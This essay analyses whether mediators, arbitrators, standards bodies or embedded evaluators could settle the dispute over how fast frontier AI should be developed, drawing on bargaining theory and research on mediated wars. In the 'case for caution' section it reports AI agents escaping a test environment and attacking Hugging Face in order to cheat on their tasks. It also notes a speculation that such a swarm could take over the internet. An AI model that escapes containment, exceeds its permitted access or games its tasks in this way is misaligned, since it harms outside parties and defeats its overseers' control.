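# Can neutral brokers resolve value conflicts over frontier AI development?

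## The dispute over AI speed and the kinds of broker proposed for it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people inside and outside those companies disagree about how fast the work should go. The pro-speed side wants frontier AI developed with little or no deliberate delay. The pro-caution side wants it slowed, limited or paused until developers have shown that their safeguards work. Neither side has persuaded the other, so people on both sides have proposed taking all or part of the dispute to a broker, a third party who would help them settle it. The broker might be a mediator, a panel of scientists, a standards body or an auditor who works inside the company. Whether a broker can help depends on what the two sides disagree about and what powers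 the broker has.

### The case for speed

People who favour faster AI development argue that delay causes deaths that AI could prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), calculates how much risk this might justify. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence today has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

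That figure depends heavily on the medical benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit under the same formula would be 33%. When Bostrom also assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, some waiting is often worthwhile, though usually a few years at most. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so they would lose the most from a delay.

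Money is also at stake. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) cites a projection that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. A slowdown at a few companies would therefore affect much more than those companies.

Another objection to a slowdown is that it binds only those who accept it. If American companies slow while Chinese ones do not, the race continues with a different leader. People who want a slower pace often grant this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

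Another worry is that regulation would entrench the leading firms. Audits and safety reports cost a trillion-dollar company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a start-up, and a company that helps to write the rules can fit them to what it already does. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia add that new rules are unnecessary because the market already rewards safety. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a post in which Zuckerberg argued that customers will not use AI agents that ignore their instructions. Meta had already delayed one of its own agents over safety and security concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. The market argument is a good one about harm to customers, but it is weaker for harm to people who aren't customers, because they can't put pressure on a company by leaving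 it.

### The case for caution

The incident that did most to revive the case for caution happened in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an unrelated platform for sharing AI models, in an attempt to cheat on their assigned tasks. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries about what a more capable swarm with the same flaws could do. He suggests that within six to twelve months one might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, but gives no calculation to support this. He also argues for slowing down because AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the result.

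The dangers include misuse as well as loss of control. Martin points to an Anthropic report on users who sought help from Claude, the company's AI model, with research that could aid in building biological weapons.

Both dangers are serious because some harms allow no second attempt. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, but nobody could study a catastrophe that killed everyone. The benefits of AI, by contrast, would still be available after a delay. Advocates of speed reply that people who died in the meantime would never receive them. Much of the dispute is about how to weigh those deaths against the chance, small or large, of such a catastrophe.

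Advocates of caution must also explain what the extra time is for. Amodei concedes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

### Why neither side is one bloc

In September 2026, Amodei proposed "pacing", the deliberate limiting of how fast frontier AI capabilities grow. The industry disagreed over both whether to slow down and who should oversee it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected the responses. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing but said that progress would remain rapid. Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, but doubted that government officials know enough to judge a new model and suggested that competitors test each other's models.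 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction and had his own plan for a standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to leaving it to "a handful of entities". Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown.

Outside the companies, many people regard even Amodei as part of the race. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark (2025) divides people who worry about AI into a camp that wants to race to superintelligence safely and a camp that wants no race, and he puts Amodei, Altman and Hassabis in the racing camp. Several people who replied rejected the division. One favoured global coordination, wanted safety work to continue in case coordination fails, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Team Human, a movement whose launch Hiscott and Hendrycks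 (2026) reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, is campaigning publicly for an international agreement to slow AI down.

Still others dislike the whole framing. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers working on the harms of AI. They thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks and neglected damage the industry was already doing, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary*. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a public discussion at Harvard in November 2025, accordingly included a skeptic alongside an accelerationist and a safety advocate.

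Whoever chooses the two sides for a broker decides much of the outcome in advance. A compromise halfway between Amodei and Zuckerberg, for example, would be a settlement between two chief executives who both intend to keep building, and everyone in Tegmark's no-race camp would reject it.

### Interests, facts and values

Part of the dispute over AI speed is a conflict of interests, over how much each side gets of something both want. Martin describes the leading labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slower pace if it could be sure the others would not use the time to pull ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after their leaders called for restraint. A broker could help here without changing anyone's mind about AI, because a trusted check that all the labs have slowed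 by the same amount might be enough.

Other disagreements concern facts, such as whether a pause would make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a model in which the systems that already exist remain dangerous during a pause, while safety research wears the danger down at a rate *m* per month. If *w* is the monthly hazard when the pause begins, a pause of *δ* months adds exposure of

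*w* × (1 − e^(−*mδ*)) / *m*.

If *m* is 0.1, a twelve-month pause adds only about as much exposure as seven months at the starting hazard. By the end of the pause, the hazard has fallen to roughly 30% of its starting level, which makes later development safer. If *m* is zero, the pause adds the full twelve months of exposure without lowering the hazard. Two people could accept this model and still disagree about the value of *m*, which depends partly on how much effort a lab devotes to safety during the pause.

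Even if both sides agreed on all of that, they would still have a conflict over values. Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now, as he states openly. Suppose both sides agree that a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that a launch in sixty years would have a 5% chance. Most people now living would be dead by then, so anyone who counts only them should launch today. Anyone who gives future generations equal weight has a strong reason to wait, because the extra five percentage points of risk apply to everyone who might ever live. Measurement also can't settle whether a company may impose even a small risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

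Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and classify each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a definition or a value. On existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

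This gives some reason to hope that a neutral inquiry could settle the dispute, but there are also reasons for doubt. The podcast guests mostly argued about how large the risk is. Whether to slow down is a further question, and Bostrom's arithmetic shows that two people who estimate the same risk can answer it differently. Speakers also left their values unstated more often than any other kind of premise. Finally, forecasts are harder to check than current facts, because the surest test of whether a failure is recoverable is for one to happen.

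So a broker may settle one layer of a dispute and leave another unresolved. A joint inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could establish what the agents did, in terms both companies accept, without settling how much risk is acceptable. A deal that slowed every lab equally would ease their rivalry, but Huang would still believe the slowdown was a mistake and Tegmark would still believe it was too little. Koçak and colleagues find the same mixture of layers in an argument about jobs. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate many jobs. Evidence might show whether displaced workers find new work without government help, but not whether the average benefit of the transition justifies the harm to those who lose by it.

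### Five kinds of broker

The proposed brokers differ most in what they can force the sides to do. A mediator cannot force them to do anything, but helps them reach their own agreement by carrying proposals between them, testing what each could accept, or keeping them talking. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents*, an article from a company that sells dispute-resolution services, proposes mediation for cases like the Hugging Face attack, with neutral engineers helping the companies agree on what happened and on how to test and notify each other in future. It concedes that a court, a regulator or an independent investigation must provide any authoritative finding the public needs.

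An arbitrator makes a decision that the sides have promised in advance to accept. For example, two labs might agree to be bound by a panel's ruling on whether a new model exceeds a capability limit. They would first have to agree on the limit, or at least on who may set it, and that is most of the dispute between the pro-speed and pro-caution sides.

Governments sometimes ask outside experts to draft rules, as California and the European Union have done for AI. These experts cannot enact the rules, but they influence them by writing the text that everyone else has to amend and by deciding which questions it leaves out.

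A standards body also writes rules, but it continues to revise them and can end up deciding, year after year, what counts as safe enough. Hassabis's proposed body would develop and run tests in areas relevant to national security. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. An industry runs this kind of organisation to set and enforce rules for its own members, sometimes under government supervision. The AI industry would probably pay for Hassabis's version too, because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and scarce staff.

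A fact-finder reports facts but makes no decisions. Amodei wants frontier companies to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that an employee has, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to doing so. An evaluator with this access can find out whether a lab keeps its promises, but others decide how to respond. Bostrom says that safety tests in general are of little use unless the people in charge are willing to act differently because of the results.

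### What "neutral" can mean

People who ask for a neutral broker may mean several things. In the strict sense, a neutral broker has no stake in which side gains. This depends on the broker's actual position, and others may see a stake that doesn't exist or miss one that does. JAMS has no evident stake in whether AI develops quickly, though it benefits when companies choose mediation. A standards body that depends on fees from AI companies has a stake in their goodwill, even if its staff are all scrupulous.

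Even treatment depends on how a broker acts, and having no stake in the outcome doesn't guarantee it. A broker with a stake can still give both sides the same notice, documents and time to speak. Musk's plan would have competitors test each other's models, so the testers would have a stake, and it relies on their rivalry to motivate them to find faults. The treatment could still be even if every model went through the same review.

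Producing even results for both sides is a third kind of neutrality, and it often conflicts with the others. An honest fact-finder who discovers that a model is dangerous helps one side and disappoints the other. If a broker splits the difference, a side can gain by opening with a more extreme demand. Equal treatment can also have unequal effects. Development continues during the talks, so even a fair six-month process gives the pro-speed side six months of what it wanted.

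### Telling a settlement from a postponement

An agreement may resolve a dispute or defer it, meaning that the sides stop contesting the question for a time but leave it open. Deferral can be useful if evidence emerges in the meantime. Four tests help distinguish resolution from deferral, but they do not measure fairness, since an agreement could pass all four and still give one side nearly everything it asked for.

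The terms should be specific enough that a breach can be proved. Amodei describes pacing as companies taking "adequate time" to make their models safe, but no outsider could prove that a company had failed to do so. His proposal on evaluators is easier to check because it includes office space, access badges and company laptops, and it is possible to verify whether METR's staff have them.

The sides should also carry out the terms. Compliance takes longer to judge than signing, and someone needs enough access to check it. By November 2026 Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which is better evidence of compliance than the promise it made in September.

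The sides should then stop fighting over the same question. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that when six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, treated the matter as finished. Within weeks Amodei was asking for legislation that included speed limits. Even silence would have been weak evidence that the conflict was resolved, since people also go quiet when they have lost.

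Finally, the agreement should survive a shock. A new model that puts one company far ahead gives that company a reason to leave, and an accident gives the pro-caution side a reason to demand more than it settled for. Such shocks come quickly in this dispute. Amodei says he changed his mind about pacing during the few months that included the Hugging Face attack, so an agreement made with him in the spring of 2026 would have been under strain by September.

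## What bargaining theory says about neutral mediators

A mediator can only help if some deal exists that both sides would accept. Bargaining theorists test this by comparing the two sides' reservation points. A side's reservation point is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. Suppose critics of an AI company want it to pause work on its next model. The company would accept a pause of up to six months, and the critics would accept no less than four. Both would prefer any pause of four to six months to no deal, and this range is called the zone of agreement.

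The two sides may still miss a deal that both would accept. A company that admits it could bear a six-month delay will probably end up with six months, so it offers two. The critics would also accept less than they demand, but they ask for a year to avoid being held to their minimum. Each side then concludes that the other will never agree. A mediator who has talked to both in private can tell them that a deal is possible, without revealing either side's limit.

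If the critics need 18 months, there is no zone of agreement. Both sides would refuse to split the difference at 12 months, which is twice what the company would accept and six months less than the critics need. A mediator can sometimes create a zone by adding another issue to the negotiation. Perhaps the critics want 18 months only because they can't see what the company is doing, and would settle for five if outside evaluators could watch its training runs. But if they think the safety research will take 18 months, giving evaluators access won't shorten the pause they need.

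Reservation points also depend on what each side expects to happen without a deal. A company that expects a legislature to impose a one-year pause will agree to a voluntary pause of more than six months. Mediators therefore spend much of their time warning each side about what the other will do if the talks fail, and the warnings help only if the side being warned believes them.

### Why a company might ignore a neutral mediator

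The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a mediator who only wants an agreement has no credibility when giving such warnings. For example, suppose a company can either insist on its own terms or concede to critics who might campaign for a strict law. Insisting is worth 10 to the company if the critics are soft and give way, and 0 if they are tough and the talks fail. Conceding is worth 5 in either case. The company thinks there is a 40% chance that the critics are tough, so insisting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. That is more than 5, so the company insists, and the talks fail 40% of the time.

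If a mediator knew whether the critics were tough and always told the company the truth, the company would insist against soft critics and concede to tough ones. Its average payoff would rise to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, and the talks would never fail.

However, a mediator who cares only about avoiding failure has no reason to say "soft". If the company hears "tough" and believes it, it concedes, and the talks succeed whether the critics are tough or soft. A mediator with perfect knowledge would lose nothing by being honest about soft critics, but any doubt makes "tough" the safer thing to say. If the mediator's judgement is right nine times in ten, critics who seem soft still have about a 7% chance of being tough, and the talks would then fail if the company heard "soft" and insisted. The mediator therefore always says "tough". The company knows this, so it ignores the mediator and insists,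 and the talks still fail 40% of the time.

A mediator who shares the company's interests would rather the company get 10 than concede needlessly and get 5. That mediator will say the critics are soft when they seem soft, so the company can believe a warning that they are tough. Even if the mediator is wrong one time in ten, honest advice raises the company's average payoff to 7.5 and cuts failures to 4%.

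In Kydd's full model, two sides divide something of fixed size. One side makes an offer without knowing how much a fight would cost the other, and the other side accepts or fights. Mediators are biased toward a side if they rank the possible settlements as that side does, and unbiased if they don't care which settlement the sides choose. Every mediator in the model prefers an agreement to a fight. To give honest advice, mediators need at least some bias toward the side they advise, and they need more of it the more they want to avoid a fight. Their bias must also stay below a fairly high limit, because a mediator who cares more about that side's cause than the side itself does would urge it to hold out too long.

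Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, so he had a reason to give it even if it was false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

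These cases give the argument only limited support. Haig leaned toward the other side, so his failure shows that people distrust a mediator who favors their opponent, but not that they distrust a neutral one. Chernomyrdin succeeded only after NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months, and Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the threat of invasion mattered little. The claim about neutral mediators rests mainly on the logic of the model.

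If that logic is right, an AI company would learn more from an investor who wants AI built quickly and warns that a strict law is coming than from a professional mediator who gives the same warning. Kydd's 2002 draft of *Which Side Are You On?* suggests that the critics might have to accept a go-between who favors the company, because refusing could look like an attempt to hide weakness. They might even prefer one, since a friend of the company is best placed to convince it that they are serious.

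In the draft, Kydd also shows that honest mediation can do harm. A nervous side that would have made a large concession may hold out after hearing that its opponent is weak, and the mediator is sometimes wrong about that. In the numerical example, mediation raises the chance of war by up to about three percentage points in some conditions and lowers it by up to seven in others. Kydd adds that neutral experts might be believable when both sides are unsure about the same fact, such as the likely effects of an agreement. That would cover many questions about AI risk, but it is a conjecture that Kydd doesn't model.

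### Vouching for a promise to slow down

Mediators also try to persuade each side that the other will keep its word. Rival AI labs lack that assurance when each fears slowing down alone. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, models this kind of mistrust. Each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A side that cheats a cooperating partner gets *b*, and the partner loses *a*. A side is trustworthy if its *b* is no greater than 1, because it then gains nothing by cheating a partner who cooperates. If it believes that the other will cooperate with probability *θ*, it will cooperate only when

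*θ* − (1 − *θ*) × *a* ≥ *θ* × *b*.

For a lab with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, that means *θ* must be at least two-thirds. So two trustworthy labs can keep racing only because neither is confident enough in the other, and a mediator who could vouch for both might get them to stop.

In this situation bias is harmful. A mediator who would be glad to see one lab take advantage of the other will vouch for the favoured lab regardless of the truth, and a mediator who only wants cooperation will vouch for both. Both labs can believe a mediator only if the mediator prefers no deal to a deal in which either lab cheats. Someone with a moderate view of the issue, such as a person who thinks both labs should slow down by about the same amount, might well have this preference.

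A mediator who hopes for more work has another reason to be honest, and Kydd (2006) finds that concern for reputation can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, makes a related point about insiders, who can't risk misleading either side because they must keep dealing with both afterwards. But concern for reputation does more to keep mediators honest about promises than about warnings. If a mediator vouches for a lab that then cheats, people may find out, but if a company concedes because a mediator said its critics were tough, nobody learns whether the critics would have fought.

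Rauchhaus (2006) studied warnings in a model much like Kydd's and concluded that neutral mediators are believable, which seems to contradict Kydd. Kydd explains that the two define neutrality differently. For Rauchhaus, a mediator is neutral if their preferred outcome lies between the settlements on offer. Someone who thinks five months is the right length for a pause could be neutral in this sense. For Kydd, a neutral mediator would be equally happy with one month or eighteen. In both models, a mediator who cares only about getting a deal is ineffective. Both sides in the AI dispute might therefore do better with a broker who holds known, moderate views on AI than with one who has no views.

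### What a mediator can learn from the two sides

Kydd assumes the mediator already knows something the listener doesn't. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, consider a mediator who has to learn that information from the two sides. In their example, two countries contest a territory. War would cost the first country a tenth of the territory's value and the second either a tenth or a half, with equal probability. Only the second country knows which.

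Suppose the first country has a 40% chance of winning a war but doesn't know how much damage the war would do to the second country. It can safely demand half the territory, because the second country will accept that whether the damage would be high or low. It can also demand 90%, which the second country will accept only if the damage would equal half the territory's value. Allowing for the risk of war, the larger demand is worth 60% of the territory on average. The first country therefore makes the larger demand, and war follows half the time.

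A mediator could prevent these wars by finding out the second country's true cost of fighting and passing it on. But the country gets 10% of the territory if it admits that its cost is high and 50% if it claims that its cost is low, so if its cost is high, it will lie to any mediator who would pass on its answer. It has no reason to lie to a mediator who will keep the answer secret, but a secret answer can't help prevent a war. Fey and Ramsay prove that no mediator of any bias, using any procedure, can solve this problem. If the mediator's only source is the two sides, mediation achieves nothing they couldn't achieve by talking directly.

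When India and Pakistan came close to war in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates brought intelligence and the results of war games, which neither government could have got from the other. In the AI dispute, a retired judge who shuttles between a lab and its critics has to rely on what they choose to say, whereas an evaluator who works inside the lab can check the lab's claims directly.

### Mediation compared with arbitration

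Fey and Ramsay's result applies when each side's secret is how much a fight would hurt it. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study the case where the secret is about strength, which affects what both sides would get from a fight. They find that a mediator can prevent just as many fights as an arbitrator.

Their formulas give round numbers in the following case. Two sides contest something worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it. A strong side would get 60 from fighting a weak one, while two sides of equal strength would get 40 each. Each side has a 40% chance of being strong, and knows its own strength but not the other's.

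A strong side that knew its opponent was weak would refuse anything less than 60. The best arbitrator awards it 57.5 and can enforce the award. A mediator can't enforce a settlement, but can leave the strong side unsure of its opponent's strength. The mediator hears both sides in private. When one is strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes 60 for the strong side and 40 for the weak one three-quarters of the time, and an even split the rest of the time. The mediator also proposes an even split to some pairs of strong opponents, so a strong side that receives this proposal can't tell which kind of opponent it has. In this example the two kinds are equally likely, so fighting would bring it 50 on average and it does no worse by accepting. Its average share against a weak opponent is ¾ × 60 + ¼ × 50 = 57.5, the same as under arbitration.

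Weak sides must also have a reason not to pose as strong ones, so when both sides claim to be strong, the mediator gives up five times in eight and they fight. The overall chance of a fight is 10%, again the same as under arbitration. If the sides told each other their strength directly, the chance could not fall below about 13%, because a strong side would always find out when its opponent was weak.

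The mediator needs confidentiality for this, and must also be ready to walk away. Hörner and colleagues conclude that mediation may be no better than direct talks unless the mediator firmly commits to quitting in some cases. That commitment would be hard for a mediator whose reputation depends on announcing an AI accord. Confidentiality is also hard to keep when many of the people affected want to know what the companies are conceding.

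The mediator in this model follows a procedure that both sides know in advance, whereas Kydd's is free to say anything. When mediators can bind themselves this way, bias often matters less. Salamanca, in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, finds that under most conditions the direction of the bias makes no difference to the outcome. Salamanca also questions Kydd's assumption that mediators start out well informed, since Haig presumably learned about British resolve from the British. In the model in *Biased Mediation*, however, a biased mediator can make peace as well as an unbiased one but gives the favoured side a larger share.

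### How the default outcome shapes the deal

The more patient side also tends to get a larger share, even if the mediator favours nobody. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed why in a 1982 model in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide something, and each round of delay makes it worth less to them. If a side's patience is 0.95, it values a share received next round at 95% of the same share now. The first proposer's patience is *d1* and the other side's is *d2*.

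When the first side proposes, it has to offer the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If *x* is the share the first side keeps when it proposes, and *y* is the share the other side would keep when its own turn came, then 1 − *x* = *d2* × *y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *d1* × *x*. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*).

With *d1* = 0.95 and *d2* = 0.80, the first side gets 0.20 / 0.24, or about 83%. Going first matters little here, because the more patient side would still get 79% if the other side proposed first. As *d1* approaches 1, where the first side loses nothing by waiting, its share approaches 100%.

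In the AI dispute, each side's patience depends largely on what happens if they reach no agreement. Frontier development continues during the talks, so waiting does little harm to the pro-speed side, while the pro-caution side is worse off each month as the models become more capable. Even people who want AI quickly because it might save lives can be patient in the talks, since slow talks don't delay the technology.

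A mediator who treats both sides fairly doesn't remove this advantage. Suppose an agreement would be worth 100. Without an agreement, the pro-speed side would get 70 and the pro-caution side nothing, so agreeing adds 30. If the mediator splits that gain evenly, the pro-speed side ends up with 85 and the pro-caution side with 15. Suppose instead that a law stops development until the sides agree, so that without an agreement the pro-speed side would get 10 and the pro-caution side 60. Agreeing still adds 30, but an even split now leaves the pro-speed side with 25 and the pro-caution side with 75. The mediator is equally fair in both cases, and the shares differ only because the default, what each side gets without an agreement, has changed. So a broker who leaves the default alone will tend to produce an agreement that favors the same side the default does.

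Unlike a legislature or a court, a mediator usually can't change what happens without an agreement. The most a mediator can do is refuse to begin until the sides agree on a standstill, such as a promise not to start larger training runs during the talks. The pro-speed side has little reason to accept a standstill unless it fears a worse outcome if it refuses.

The pro-speed side keeps its advantage from the default only while it expects the default to last, and it sometimes fears something worse. A serious accident could lead to a much stricter law than the critics are asking for now, and companies preparing to sell shares to the public may make concessions to end the uncertainty. If the pro-speed side's patience fell from 0.95 to 0.80 while the other side's stayed at 0.80, its share as first proposer would fall from 83% to 56%.

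### When postponement is worthwhile

Delay can still be good for both sides if they are about to learn something. Suppose they agree that a limit on one kind of training would bring a benefit of 60 if the resulting models are dangerous and a loss of 40 if they are safe. They put the chance of danger at one half. Imposing the limit now is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 on average. If they wait for a study that will show whether the models are dangerous, they can impose the limit only if it is needed, which is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 on average. Waiting is therefore better as long as the harm from the delay is less than 20.

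The downsides of waiting for a study include any harm the models do in the meantime. A three-month study could easily be worth waiting for when a three-year one is not, but if the harm might be irreversible, even three months could be too long without some temporary limit. The study must also be able to change the decision. If the company would keep training or its critics would demand the limit regardless of the result, waiting only prolongs the default.

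Good terms for a deferral would specify the study, the deadline, what each side will do in response to each result, and what happens if the deadline passes without a clear answer. A slow or inconclusive study benefits the pro-speed side if development continues by default, and the pro-caution side if a temporary limit stays in force. A broker who drafts the deferral chooses which side benefits, or leaves the existing incentive in place by not specifying a default.

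### Where the models fail for disputes about values

All these models assume the sides could settle by dividing something or by cooperating. The length of a pause can be divided, but the question of whether a company may impose a small risk of death on people who never agreed to it can't be divided in the same way. Someone who believes it may not won't regard a six-month pause, followed by the same risk, as a third of an 18-month one. People may also refuse on principle to trade some values for money or other benefits, in which case adding issues to the talks creates no zone of agreement.

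The models also assume that ignorance is the main obstacle to a settlement. In the examples from Kydd and from Fey and Ramsay, the sides would settle peacefully if they knew the truth about each other. The sides in a value conflict may understand each other perfectly and still disagree. A mediator can correct each side's mistakes about how hard the other will fight, which may produce a truce, but the losing side will have a reason to reopen the question once it grows stronger.

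A moderate mediator is also harder to find in a value conflict. If one side wants a four-month pause and the other wants six, a mediator who favours five stands between them. There may be no such midpoint between people who count only those alive now and people who give future generations equal weight. A mediator who gives future people half weight takes a moral position that both sides may reject.

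Finally, the models include only the interests of the negotiating parties. A deal can suit the company and its critics and still be bad for patients waiting for a cure or for people not yet born. A broker can often leave outsiders to protect their own interests in a dispute over market share, but the sides in the AI dispute disagree partly about how much outsiders should count. A broker who leaves them out has therefore already decided part of the dispute.

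## What the record of mediated wars shows

Most of the statistical evidence on mediators comes from wars and international crises. Political scientists have recorded who mediated, which side the mediators had supported, whether the two sides signed an agreement and, less often, whether the peace lasted. These records can be used to test Kydd's argument that a mediator who only wants an agreement has no credibility. They are also the closest evidence on whether mediators settle disputes or postpone them, because a war that ended decades ago has had time to start again.

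### Biased mediators in civil wars

The main evidence in favour of biased mediators comes from civil wars. Svensson (2007), in *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers*, studied every armed conflict within a state between 1989 and 2003. Mediators who favoured the government made a negotiated settlement more likely, while those who favoured the rebels had no statistically significant effect.

Svensson explains the difference by what each side risks when it signs. The government gives up some of its authority, while the rebels gain recognition, time and access to official posts, which they could use to resume the war from a stronger position. The government therefore needs more reassurance about the other side than the rebels do. A mediator on the government's side can provide it, because such a mediator has little reason to vouch for rebels who intend to cheat. This mediator may also be able to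 talk the government into concessions that it would refuse a stranger.

Almost half of the mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator, and the mediators' loyalties can then offset each other. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, found that teams with a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement, though only if the team was small. In civil wars between 1975 and 2004, international organisations whose member states backed both sides did better as mediators than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict, according to *Leanings and Dealings*. On this evidence, two brokers with opposing loyalties may do better than one neutral broker. In the AI dispute, such a pair might be an investor in a lab and an adviser to the campaigners who want it to slow down.

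### Neutral third parties and binding decisions

Neutral third parties do better in a different kind of dispute, governments' rival claims to land, rivers and seas. Gent and Shannon (2011), in *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms*, found that unbiased third parties were more effective in these disputes, but mainly because of the work governments gave them. Governments tended to use biased third parties for light tasks, such as helping the two sides communicate, and were more willing to let unbiased ones arbitrate. Attempts with a biased third party also covered fewer of the issues in dispute.

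Neutrality seems to have helped in these cases by making governments willing to hand over the decision, not by making a mediator more persuasive. A binding ruling has its own advantages, since it gives leaders someone else to blame for an unpopular concession and makes it harder for them to back out afterwards. Beardsley and Lo (2014), in *Third-Party Conflict Management and the Willingness to Make Concessions*, found that mediation was much more limited than arbitration and court rulings as a way of getting one side to concede more than the other.

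Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, goes further, arguing that biased mediation is relatively ineffective. If so, the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to get involved, perhaps because governments rarely mediate in wars where they have no stake. Beber supports the claim about bias with qualitative evidence rather than statistics, so the paper doesn't refute Svensson's result. But it does give a reason to ask why biased mediators get involved in the wars they do.

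### Why the findings conflict

Researchers mean different things by "biased". In a 2008 article that Menninga summarises, Burcu Savun separates absolute bias from relative bias. Absolute bias is a mediator's leaning toward one side considered alone, while relative bias also takes account of the mediator's ties to the other side. Someone who has invested heavily in one AI lab has an absolute bias toward it, but if they have invested just as much in a rival lab, their relative bias between the two is zero. Savun argues that relative bias matters more to the outcome, so a study that measures only absolute bias could wrongly classify this investor as biased.

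Svensson counts a mediation effort as biased if any of its mediators is biased, so his biased group includes teams with both neutral and biased mediators. Some of the success he credits to bias may come from combining the two, and he suggests that such coalitions might be particularly effective.

The two sides may also judge a mediator's bias differently from researchers, who usually look at its past support for one side. In Sri Lanka, Norway helped the rebel Tamil Tigers build the organisation they needed for the peace process, and seemed to favour them over the Sinhalese majority. Svensson thinks mediators can hardly avoid this when one side is much weaker, because treating both sides alike hurts the weaker side, while helping it looks like joining it. A broker who paid for technical advisers to help a small campaign group negotiate with a trillion-dollar company would face the same complaint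 of bias.

Studies also define success differently. Svensson's 2007 study counts negotiated settlements, but a settlement may not stop the fighting. Menninga examined both outcomes and found that a balanced team made an agreement more likely, but the team's effect on whether the agreement stopped the violence didn't follow the expected pattern.

A larger problem is that nobody assigns mediators to wars at random. Suppose that 80% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones would settle without help, and that a mediator raises the chance of a settlement by ten percentage points in either kind. If there are 100 disputes of each kind, and mediators take on 80 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones, 42 of their 100 disputes will settle, compared with 68 of the 100 they leave alone. Anyone who compared only those totals would conclude that the mediators did harm, even though they helped in both kinds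 of dispute.

Mediators can also get too much credit. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, gives the example of Camp David, where President Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel in 1978. Carter often gets the credit for the peace that followed. But five wars had already taught the two countries how damaging fighting was, and the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had taken a great political risk by visiting Jerusalem the year before. They agreed to such public talks because a deal already looked possible. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, by contrast, one mediator after another failed to end the war of 1998 to 2002. Seven states and several rebel groups were fighting in it, so even a good mediator would probably have failed.

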